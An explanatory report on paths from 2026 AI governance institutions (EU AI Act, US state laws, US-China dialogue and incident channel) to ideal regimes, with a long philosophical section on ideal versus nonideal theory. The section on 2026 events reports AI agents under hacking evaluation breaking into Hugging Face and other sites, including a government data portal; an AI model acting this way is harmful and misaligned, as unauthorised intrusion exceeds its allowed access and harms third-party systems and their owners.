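# Getting from today's institutions to an ideal regime for governing advanced AI

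## What is an ideal regime for advanced AI, and what institutions exist today?

An ideal regime for governing advanced AI is a model of the institutions that would best govern the technology, given stated aims and constraints. In one such model, only a single internationally supervised project may build the most capable systems. In another, states agree to limit the computing power used for AI anywhere in the world. More modest designs leave development to private companies under public regulators, or divide governance among many bodies with partial mandates.

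The institutions of December 2026 look little like the two ambitious designs. The European Union has a binding law that gives it real powers over model developers, some American states have narrower laws, the leading companies have made promises, and the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents. It is easy to discuss where governance should end up without discussing what anyone can do from here, or the reverse. A pathway, meaning a sequence of steps from present institutions to a proposed regime, would have to cover both.

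### A name for the destination

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018. It divides the work into three clusters. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI can do, what inputs it needs and how fast it may progress. Research on AI politics covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers will compete and cooperate over it. Dafoe called the third cluster "AI ideal governance" and framed it with the question "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?"

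Researchers who work on AI politics take the rivalry between great powers as a fact and ask what follows, while those who work on ideal governance temporarily set much of that rivalry aside and ask what people would want if they could get past it. Dafoe argued that this is useful because people steer better when they have spelled out their goals, and because rivals find it easier to cooperate when they can point to a shared vision that appeals to all of them. He also asked for institutional detail (who decides what, by which voting rules, on what information) so that the result would be politically stable, and for proposals that powerful parties would have an incentive to accept.

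What the regime has to protect against is the source of most of the disagreement about its shape. Dafoe listed four catastrophic risks:

- lasting totalitarianism, which AI surveillance and manipulation could make possible;
- war between great powers, started on purpose or by accident;
- superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values;
- a slow loss of what people care about, as competition forces every actor to trade its values for power.

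Protecting people from unsafe AI can conflict with protecting them from tyranny. Dafoe argued that safety may require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and a ready ability to shut them down. A would-be dictator would want to capture an institution with such powers. Dafoe therefore saw a tension between two master principles, security and autonomy, and asked for the least infringing arrangement that would still stabilise the technology. He also wanted institutions that resist both capture by a tyrant and tyranny by a majority. Someone who gives heavy weight to the risk of tyranny will favour a different ideal regime from someone who mainly fears misaligned machines, even if they agree on every fact.

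Dafoe thought this work would be useful well before anyone could build the ideal. He argued that the governance problems of today's firms and countries overlap with the later ones, and differ mostly in whose interests need representing, how much military and economic competition there is, and how high the stakes are. Some bargains may also be possible only early on. People may agree to share the wealth that AI creates while nobody knows who will own it, but the eventual winners would refuse.

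He then wrote that, given a sufficiently appealing, realistic, self-enforcing and robust model, the problem "reduces to one of sequencing", or how to get from the present to that future. The word "reduces" understates the difficulty, since such a model is hard to produce and the sequencing may well be harder. He also called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his own document and among the people then working in the field.

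### Terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, counts 101 definitions for 69 different terms for advanced AI, so this report has to choose among them. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could be AGI without being superintelligent, and much of the argument about timing depends on how long it takes to get from one to the other.

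In 2026 President Donald Trump began to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and American officials followed him. In White House documents, "SI incidents" therefore means AI incidents of any kind, including those that involve systems already on sale.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in training measures the scale of a model. Training is the process in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its data well. A common rule of thumb for language models is

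total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

AI chips are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ such operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would finish the example in about 260 days, and 100,000 would finish it in about 26. Proposals for limiting AI often rely on counting chips because a large run needs either a great many of them or a long time, and both are hard to hide. Chips differ in computing capacity, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule requires monitoring of a run or forbids it.

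Numerical thresholds like these go out of date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the American export controls of the 1990s, which classed a computer as "high-performance" if it could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips improved, officials had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The review calls this problem governance misspecification, meaning that the law's definition is a proxy for what lawmakers care about and stops matching it over time. A FLOP threshold could fail in the same way if developers learn to get more capability out of each operation.

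Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. They can use on-site inspectors, satellite images, records of chip sales or devices on the chips themselves. How good verification has to be depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that leaves or cheats would need to build what the agreement forbids. An annual inspection may be enough if breakout takes two years, but it is useless if breakout takes three weeks.

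### The proposed end states

Most of the proposals fall under four headings. They differ above all in how much authority states would have to hand over.

| End state | Aim | Central institution | What it requires of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | End the race by letting the most capable AI come from one supervised source | An international laboratory or consortium with a monopoly at the frontier | Give up rival national and private projects; share control and benefits; accept checks for secret work |
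| Compute regime that halts or caps development | Stop or slow the growth of capability until developers can show that it is safe | A treaty body that tracks AI chips and monitors large training runs | Declare data centres and open them to inspection; forbid runs above a threshold; act against violators |
| Regulated private competition | Keep the benefits of competition and hold developers to safety duties | National or regional regulators | Pass and enforce domestic law; align standards so that firms cannot shop for the weakest |
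| Network of overlapping bodies | Cover many risks without waiting for one treaty | None: scientific panels, standards bodies, summits and bilateral channels side by side | Take part, report and coordinate; hand over little authority |

These designs are not sharply distinct. A compute regime could become the first design by allowing one project to exceed its cap. The ties within a network can strengthen until one member becomes the regulator everyone relies on.

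Dafoe's agenda has a related scale, which ranks institutions by the powers they give a third party standing between the rivals. The weakest is an international safety agency that only sets standards. Dafoe considered this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because without it nobody can say what compliance means. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization would also verify compliance, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. A stronger institution could enforce its own rulings. The strongest is the "Atomic Development Authority", named after a 1940s proposal to put dangerous nuclear materials under international ownership. For AI, this would be a development programme with a monopoly, sufficiently outside the control of the great powers.

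A single project needs something close to that last model. A compute regime needs at least the verification and sanctions of the atomic agency, and would need more if a large state cheated. The two remaining end states can start from standards alone, which is a large part of their appeal to governments that do not trust each other. Whether those two would be enough depends on how bad one thinks the risks are.

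### Laws and promises

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest binding law. It covers developers of advanced AI under its rules for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can serve many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would include the 9 × 10²⁵ example above. Developers of such models must evaluate them, look for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the Union or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

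In the United States, the same companies are regulated mostly by the states. California's 2025 law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois has also passed a law. These laws mainly require transparency. They inform officials and the public and allow a company to be punished for hiding an accident, but they give officials no general power to decide whether a model should exist.

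Unlike the statutes, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, as are laboratories' pledges to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators could learn a great deal that no regulator now sees, but a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is likely to be when outsiders would most want it.

Of the regimes in the table, Europe has a working version of regulated private competition, and the United States has a patchy one. Internationally, a network is beginning to form. The United Nations General Assembly decided in 2025 to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. The panel writes assessments but does not prescribe policy. Countries have also started making bilateral agreements. udn's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reported that the Chinese and Australian prime ministers agreed in November 2026 to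 a dialogue about AI safety, governance and applications.

### The events that moved governments

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into computers without permission. In July agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. OpenAI made its own decisions to pause training. It paused one kind for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported that in September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume when it was confident of additional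 safeguards.

Suppose a company's AI agents accidentally entered a rival country's power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. He thought a hotline could help.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments added the subject to their trade consultations and held the first AI dialogue within that framework during a round of talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*. The same officials are therefore in charge of both AI risk and tariff negotiations,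 which gives AI risk senior attention but also ties it to the state of the trade relationship.

Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, where they formalized the dialogue and agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, with two differences. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November". The White House also used the term "Super Intelligence Dialogue" where the Chinese text used "AI Dialogue", although the American side said both leaders had agreed to the new term.

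Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, suggested to the news agency AFP that a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash might count. He also asked who would be at each end of the channel.

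Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, went into these gaps after speaking to people on both sides. Chinese negotiators told it that September had been too short for specifics and that the details would come in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces the three subjects that it expected:

- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a model seriously out of control;
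- rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report;
- a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

The second of these would be a real improvement on a telephone line, because staying silent would have a consequence. But it is the account's own proposal, and Beijing has not published it as a position. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said in the account that the US federal government might be slow and that his state could try things out first.

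American expectations were lower. Bessent said in early November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve such talks. Chan added that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

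Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

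China's account gave less detail. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asked whether a commander would have to approve the operation as a whole or each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent by agreeing that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. If Bessent's version is right, the Shenzhen agreement appears to extend that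 principle to other weapons without adding a way to check compliance.

Whether the US-China AI dialogue promised for November took place, and what it produced, remains unconfirmed. The leaders' meeting was apparently not that dialogue, since five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next one as due in November. In that column, Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th as the date and were preparing the agenda within the trade mechanism. The presidents have another chance to discuss AI in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected them to meet again.

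So the firm results of three months are a channel with no publicly defined purpose and an oral understanding on weapons that the two sides describe differently. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, but that they announced no major breakthrough. These results are still more than the two governments had in the summer. Dafoe observed that international cooperation often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties and only later consolidates in institutions. On that view, a vague norm is an ordinary beginning, though many norms stay vague.

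### Why the United States declines to slow down

The American government is open to some joint safeguards but opposes a slowdown. At the Shenzhen forum, Trump told the other leaders that AI needed watching, but that his government opposed any form of strict regulation and would not let controls stifle AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп се обяви срещу всяка форма на строги регулации срещу изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report based on AFP.

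The main reason is China. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The day after the summit, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the remark from CBS News. In the same remarks, he called the United States and China the only leading players, with the United States ahead, and said that they could work together on safeguards. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, read this as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while Washington keeps its advantage.

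Giving up part of a lead in AI for an agreement that nobody can verify would be reckless if that lead protects a country from attack. This supports Bessent's position, but it justifies refusing to slow down alone much better than refusing a joint slowdown. To refuse a joint slowdown, one has to believe that verification would fail, that China would cheat and get away with it, or that the technology's dangers are smaller than the dangers of coming second. Bessent's published remarks don't make clear which of these he believes.

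In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe conjectured that cooperation on AI becomes more likely when the parties see a strong interest in agreement, trust each other, know what an agreement should look like, can check compliance easily, risk little if the other side defects, and have little incentive to defect themselves. He thought AI did poorly on the last four. A party that believes whoever wins AI wins everything has about the strongest possible incentive to defect, and it also stands to lose more if the other side defects. Dafoe was more hopeful about interest and trust, partly because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races.

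American policy on chips follows from the same belief. In mid-November, days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that rented data centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

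China's commerce ministry replied that the new rules broke understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. It then extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which makers of chips and military equipment need.

These controls show that a government can govern AI through computing power on a large scale. The United States uses them to stay ahead of a rival. A compute regime would use much the same information about where chips are to hold everyone back, including the United States. After years of chip controls, Chinese officials may find it hard to see a proposal for worldwide chip monitoring as anything but another attempt to keep the United States ahead.

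### The missing inspector

None of these institutions gives an international body the right to enter a data centre, examine a training run, and order its owner to shrink or stop it. The European Commission comes closest, as a supranational authority that can evaluate models and take them off the market in 27 countries. But its leverage comes from that market, so it has little power over a laboratory in Texas or Shenzhen that trains a model for its own use, or for its own government, and never offers it in Europe. The American Commerce Department can cut off the chips needed for a training run, but it answers to one of the competing governments. The UN panel can only report on a run, and the incident channel could only carry messages about one that had gone wrong.

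Chan noted that the two leading AI countries have no arms control agreement for AI, and he did not expect one soon. Even the weakest body on Dafoe's scale, an agency that sets common safety standards, would go beyond Bessent's offer in November to exchange information about testing.

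## Can a model of the ideal regime tell anyone what to do now?

Suppose an American negotiator had wanted more from the November talks than an exchange of testing practices. She could have pushed for a common safety standard, penalties for hiding incidents, or inspectors in data centres. Would a detailed picture of the final regime have helped her choose? Political philosophers have argued for decades over nearly the same question about justice. Some think reformers need a picture of the best arrangement. Others think such a picture is useless, or even harmful because it tempts people to give up achievable gains.

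### Whether reform needs a target

The dispute starts from John Rawls's distinction between ideal and nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that its members follow its rules and that conditions are favourable. Nonideal theory deals with the world as it is, where people break the rules and some countries are too poor to support just institutions. Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought nonideal theory depended on it. Once people know the goal, they can look for steps towards it that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens 2014) uses the term "Target View" for the idea that a political ideal serves as a long-term goal for reform.

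A. John Simmons's *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) defends Rawls's view that ideal theory should come before nonideal theory. Its main argument is that a reform can remove a real injustice and still make it harder for society to become just later. Someone who looks only at the immediate injustice cannot detect this.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, that reformers don't need a target. He made the case again in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he called for a theory that compares real options. A climber can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. In the same way, people can see that a society with less famine is more just than one with more, whatever they think perfect justice would be.

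Sen also denied that knowing the ideal is enough to choose between imperfect alternatives. In his example, someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. Similarly, an arrangement that resembles the ideal can be worse than one that doesn't. In AI governance, a chip-monitoring agency run by one of two rival powers would provide part of a compute regime, but it could still be worse than no agency if the other power treated it as a weapon.

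*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant but accepts his claim that theorists should spend more of their effort on changes that would make the world more just. The second claim was a complaint about a discipline that had produced many ideals. AI governance had the opposite problem in 2018, when Dafoe found that ideal governance was its least developed part. Someone could therefore agree with Sen about philosophy and still want more ideal theory about AI.

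Simmons replies to Sen with the same mountain analogy. The higher of two nearby peaks may lie in the wrong direction, so a society that climbs it has further to go and may have to come down first. According to a review on the website of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the rule "just go up" can be followed from any starting point but can strand people on top of a small hill. Mathematicians call such a place a local optimum, a point from which every step leads down although there is much higher ground elsewhere.

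Steinhoff (2015) replied in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"* that Simmons and other defenders had failed to rescue Rawls's version of ideal theory, although he accepted that some kinds are useful. One can also defend an ideal without claiming that it is useful. *Gaus on Ideal Justice* (Räikkä, 2017) quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who considers it a mistake to judge a theory of justice by whether anyone could put its principles into practice. That may be right about justice, but a regime for governing AI is supposed to be a tool, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about one that could never help.

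### How far anyone can see

Gerald Gaus accepted the point about small hills but drew a different conclusion. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he argued that reformers often face The Choice, his term for deciding whether to take a fairly certain improvement nearby or give it up to pursue a far less certain ideal. *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (Holbo, 2016) sums up the resulting advice by saying that you should probably climb the mountain you are on, because you probably cannot see the highest one from there.

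Gaus (2018) worked through an example in a reply to his critics. A society has to organise four things: the supply of public goods, the supply of private goods, the distribution of income and the distribution of jobs. It can use a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote for each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible societies. Gaus then took the standpoint of a democratic socialist and gave some of these societies illustrative scores for justice.

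| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Income | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Step away from the ideal | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

The step towards the ideal lowers justice because the market still decides incomes, so rich people can buy influence over the new votes on public goods. This gives them more control over public goods than they had when officials were in charge. The other step makes incomes fairer, but it moves away from self-government by handing the economy to an elite of experts. Deciding which society is further from the ideal takes some interpretation. If one counts differences, the bureaucratic society differs from the ideal in three of the four areas, as the present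 one does. Gaus's socialist places the bureaucratic society further away because of what she thinks self-government means, and a socialist who trusted officials more might judge the distances differently.

She can't simply score all 81 societies and plan a route, because their parts affect each other. Gaus borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman in which an organism has N genes, each linked to K others. If K is zero, the value of the whole is the sum of its parts, so one can reach the top by improving each part separately. As K rises, changing one part alters the value of others, and the landscape becomes rugged, with many local peaks.

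In the extreme case, the scores of neighbouring societies are completely unrelated. Each of the 81 societies has eight neighbours that differ from it in one area, and a one in nine chance of scoring higher than all eight. There should therefore be about nine local peaks, only one of which is the highest. With ten areas, there are 59,049 societies with 20 neighbours each, and about 2,800 local peaks.

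Both sides can use this result. Where the parts hardly interact, a reformer can follow Sen and do without an ideal. Where they interact strongly, Simmons is right that making one improvement after another will usually leave her on a minor peak. But the same interaction gives her little hope of finding the highest one, because she can infer little about distant societies from what she knows about nearby ones. Gaus expected people who got closer to their ideal to revise it drastically, and perhaps to find that they had already passed something better. Carroll, in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, adds that the usual accounts of the path to the ideal are too simple.

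Wiens (2017) questioned the mountain metaphor itself, arguing that a metaphor can blind people once it comes to define a subject. Health officials who thought of vaccination purely as a thermostat, with more people getting vaccinated when disease rises, would neglect budgets and local culture. Gaus replied that his landscape had stopped being a metaphor, much as game theory outgrew the board games it took its vocabulary from. "Peak" and "rugged" have exact definitions in Kauffman's model. Those definitions answer the complaint about rigour, but they don't show that real institutions interact strongly enough for the model to apply. Gaus's evidence for that was the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up an institution depend heavily on each other and on local conditions.

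The rules in a regime for AI seem to depend on each other at least as much. A cap on training does little without inspections, and inspections do little if nobody is ready to act on the findings. A monopoly for one project might be tolerable under shared control but frightening without it. So a partial version of an attractive regime could easily be worse than what exists now. A related result in economics, the theorem of the second best, is that when one condition of an ideal cannot be met, meeting all the others may not be the best option.

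Disagreement is another difficulty. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes Gaus's view that people who think alike can imagine few alternatives to their own society, while a diverse group sees more of them but cannot agree on what it is looking for. The American and Chinese governments could probably think of more possible regimes together than either could alone, but they would rate them differently.

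### Putting numbers on the choice

The numbers in this part are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. A government can have a nearby improvement worth 55 for certain. Or it can pursue an ideal worth 90, which it reaches with probability p. If it fails it ends up at 25, because it has used up its allies' goodwill and perhaps damaged institutions that worked. If the government goes by expected value, it should pursue the ideal only if

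90p + 25(1 − p) > 55,

which means that p must exceed 30/65, or about 0.46.

Now suppose the planners have overrated the ideal and it is really worth 60. By the same calculation, p must then exceed 30/35, or about 0.86. The planners do not know about their mistake, so they still use 0.46. If their chance of success is 0.6, they go ahead, expecting 64 on average. They actually get 46 on average, which is less than the option they turned down was worth. Gaus argues that the 90 is the figure most likely to be wrong, because it is the value given to the arrangement least like anything people have lived under.

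People who fear AI catastrophe will doubt that the 55 is certain. If weak rules leave a one-in-five chance of a disaster worth 0, the nearby improvement has an expected value of only 44, and the ideal becomes the better bet once p exceeds 0.29. Much of the disagreement about ambitious regimes for AI is about how likely that disaster is. Someone who thinks modest regulation will hold has a safe option, and Gaus would tell her to take it. But his contrast between the certain and the uncertain largely disappears for anyone who expects modest regulation to end in disaster, because she has no safe option.

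The comparison so far assumes that the two courses exclude each other, but the nearby improvement may be a step towards the ideal. Suppose the government first makes the improvement, worth 55, and then tries for the ideal. Because it has built something durable, a failed attempt now leaves it at 40. The further attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds 15/50, or 0.30, a much lower threshold than before. The step is worth taking even if it makes the ideal somewhat less likely. If the government had an even chance of reaching the ideal directly, the expected value would be 57.5. It would do just as well by taking the step first, even if its chance from there were only 0.35.

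An improvement may instead put the ideal permanently out of reach. Suppose the present is worth 50, the improvement 55 and the ideal 90. A government that waits has a chance r of finding a safe route to the ideal later, and stays at 50 if it finds none. Waiting is then worth 50 + 40r, which is more than 55 when r exceeds one in eight. This example illustrates Simmons's case. A reformer who compared only the immediate options would always choose the improvement, and would often be wrong.

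With AI, waiting usually carries a risk even in the blocking case. Developers keep building more capable systems, so the 50 may well shrink while governments hold out for something better.

This gives the negotiator a partial answer. She needs some idea of where she wants to end up to tell whether a measure is a step towards it or a block. She does not need to know that the regime she has in mind is worth 90, or that it is the best possible one. An international register of AI chips looks like a step towards a compute regime, because the regime would need one. A treaty with a very high training threshold is harder to judge, because it would give inspectors practice but also let governments tell voters that they had dealt with the problem.

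Räikkä thinks people often see a conflict where there is none. He separates two kinds of claim about the real world. Policy claims are about how best to live with some bad fact, taken as given, and removal claims are about how to get rid of it. In one of his examples, a school principal sets up two committees, one to find out how to end bullying and the other to handle the cases that will occur in the meantime. She cannot afford enough meetings for both, and neither finishes its work. The two aims were compatible but clashed because money was short. Räikkä believes such clashes usually have a fairly easy solution.

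The distrust between the United States and China is a bad fact of this kind. An incident channel is designed to work despite the distrust, while research on verification is meant to remove one of its causes. Governments could logically do both, but they have few experts who understand both chips and treaties, and American and Chinese officials discuss AI risk in the same talks as tariffs. More money could solve the budget problem of Räikkä's principal, but a government would have a harder problem if its rival saw its research on inspections as preparation for espionage.

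### The objections to ideal governance for AI

People who work on AI have had a smaller version of this dispute, over whether Dafoe's ideal governance is worth anyone's time. Critics worry that it is dangerous, discourages people and does not help them act.

The first worry, which goes back to the liberal critics of the Soviet Union, is that a blueprint for a perfect society leaves little room for people who want to live differently. If the blueprint is attractive enough, its believers may also be tempted to drop ordinary safeguards or excuse suffering now for the sake of the end. One answer is that a design for institutions can fix who may train a large model and who inspects the data centre without prescribing anyone's religion, work or family life. Robert Nozick described a utopia made up of many different communities that people are free to leave. One can also treat the plan as provisional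 and change it when someone thinks of something better.

These answers work better for some regimes than for others. A treaty that caps training can stay fairly neutral about the good life, and its members could later raise the cap. A project that alone controls superintelligence would have enormous influence over how everyone lives, whatever its charter says. If its controllers came to like their position, perhaps nobody else could revise the plan.

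The second worry is that a picture of a far better world can demoralize people by making the present look hopeless, and it can also strike them as odd. Advocates may do better to talk about extinction, which nearly everyone agrees would be bad, than about a future that people will disagree on. Plausibly, some people who would turn away from a warning will work toward a hopeful vision. But that justifies only a few good visions, not a whole field of research on institutional detail, which few readers will find inspiring.

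A model of the ideal regime should be judged mainly by whether it helps people decide what to do. The choice of a distant goal affects policy now. For example, if people want machines to take over the dull jobs and leave the skilled and caring ones to humans, governments should encourage AI that works alongside people. If they want machines to do all the work, governments should think about a universal basic income. The difficulty is that nobody knows how AI will develop, so any fixed plan will turn out to be wrong somewhere. Defenders of such models reply that a goal can be broad enough to allow several routes, and that planning can teach people what they want even if they never carry out the plan.

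A further objection is that an accurate description of the distant regime would probably sound bizarre to people today, because AI could change society at least as much as the last thousand years did. An educated subject of a medieval king would have found modern democracy just as baffling. He might have asked how there can be order when the ruler has no royal blood, or how a country that lives on lending at interest can escape God's punishment. Researchers who publish such bizarre-sounding descriptions may also lose credibility that they need for more urgent work.

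Ideal governance could be limited to the near future, where the institutions would look familiar, but then it starts to look like the institutional design that others already do under a different name. The more serious form of the objection is about knowledge. If the medieval subject could not have judged whether a democracy would work, people today are in a poor position to judge a regime for a world full of artificial minds. Gaus would have expected this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the moral philosopher Will MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like.

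This objection hardly applies to the nearer designs. A compute regime would consist largely of inspectors, registers and treaty meetings. Diplomats understand all of these, so they can picture such a regime even if they may be unable to agree on it.

### A direction without a destination

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to reason about governance after superintelligence without describing the final regime. They asked how people's priorities should change if superintelligence is coming, whatever political views they start with, rather than arguing for one political philosophy or assuming one and seeing what followed.

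The "vector field" approach is named after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point stands for a political position, and the arrow shows which way policy should move from there. If a person now gives some objective a weight X, then under the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, she should give it the weight f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f_Y adds the same amount to everyone's X, so an egalitarian and a libertarian move in the same direction and remain far apart. The method is useful only if f_Y has some such pattern, because if superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f_Y would just be a long list of separate answers.

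They also left out shifts that nobody would want everyone to make. If AI gave each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, the general rule would be "attack each other more". Neither rival would want that rule, so they excluded it. That leaves a list of desiderata, or qualities that a good policy would have, under four headings.

| Heading | What would be special about the situation | Where policy should shift |
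|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous possible gains, a real chance of destruction, races between developers, rapid upheaval | Progress that is safe and also reasonably quick; a way to impose drastic controls if a failure to coordinate would otherwise be catastrophic; less turbulence |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk; wealth and power may concentrate or change hands; nobody yet knows who will win | Some benefit for everyone; small sums for values that cost little to satisfy; continuity |
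| Population | Digital minds that may be able to suffer and that anyone can copy cheaply | Protection against mistreatment; coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
| Process | A new, highly technical and fast-moving situation that may undermine norms such as consent | Wise decision-makers who understand the technology; an ability to act fast, or to slow development down; rules that can adapt |

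The demand that everyone should benefit illustrates this reasoning. It starts from the premise that building superintelligence carries some risk of killing everybody, including people who never agreed to that risk and will never have a say in it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Ordinary fairness requires people who endanger others to compensate them. A court can usually order payment after the damage, but if everybody were dead, nobody would be left to pay or to sue. The compensation therefore has to come if things go well, as a share of the gains for everyone who was exposed to the risk.

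Two further premises strengthen the case. The first is that nobody knows yet which company or country will end up rich, and most people would rather be sure of a comfortable share than gamble on getting everything, so a sharing agreement works like insurance. The second is that economic growth would make generosity cheap. In 2017, 5 per cent of the world economy would have given each person a little over $500. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75 before the same percentage could pay every person $40,000 a year. A voter who thinks a worldwide basic income absurd today could consistently support one after such growth.

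The fairness argument affects people differently depending on their existing views. An egalitarian, who already wanted broad sharing, now wants it more. A libertarian who opposes redistribution but believes that people must pay for the dangers they impose on others gains a reason to support sharing in this one case. The argument won't persuade someone who gives no weight to fairness, though the insurance argument may.

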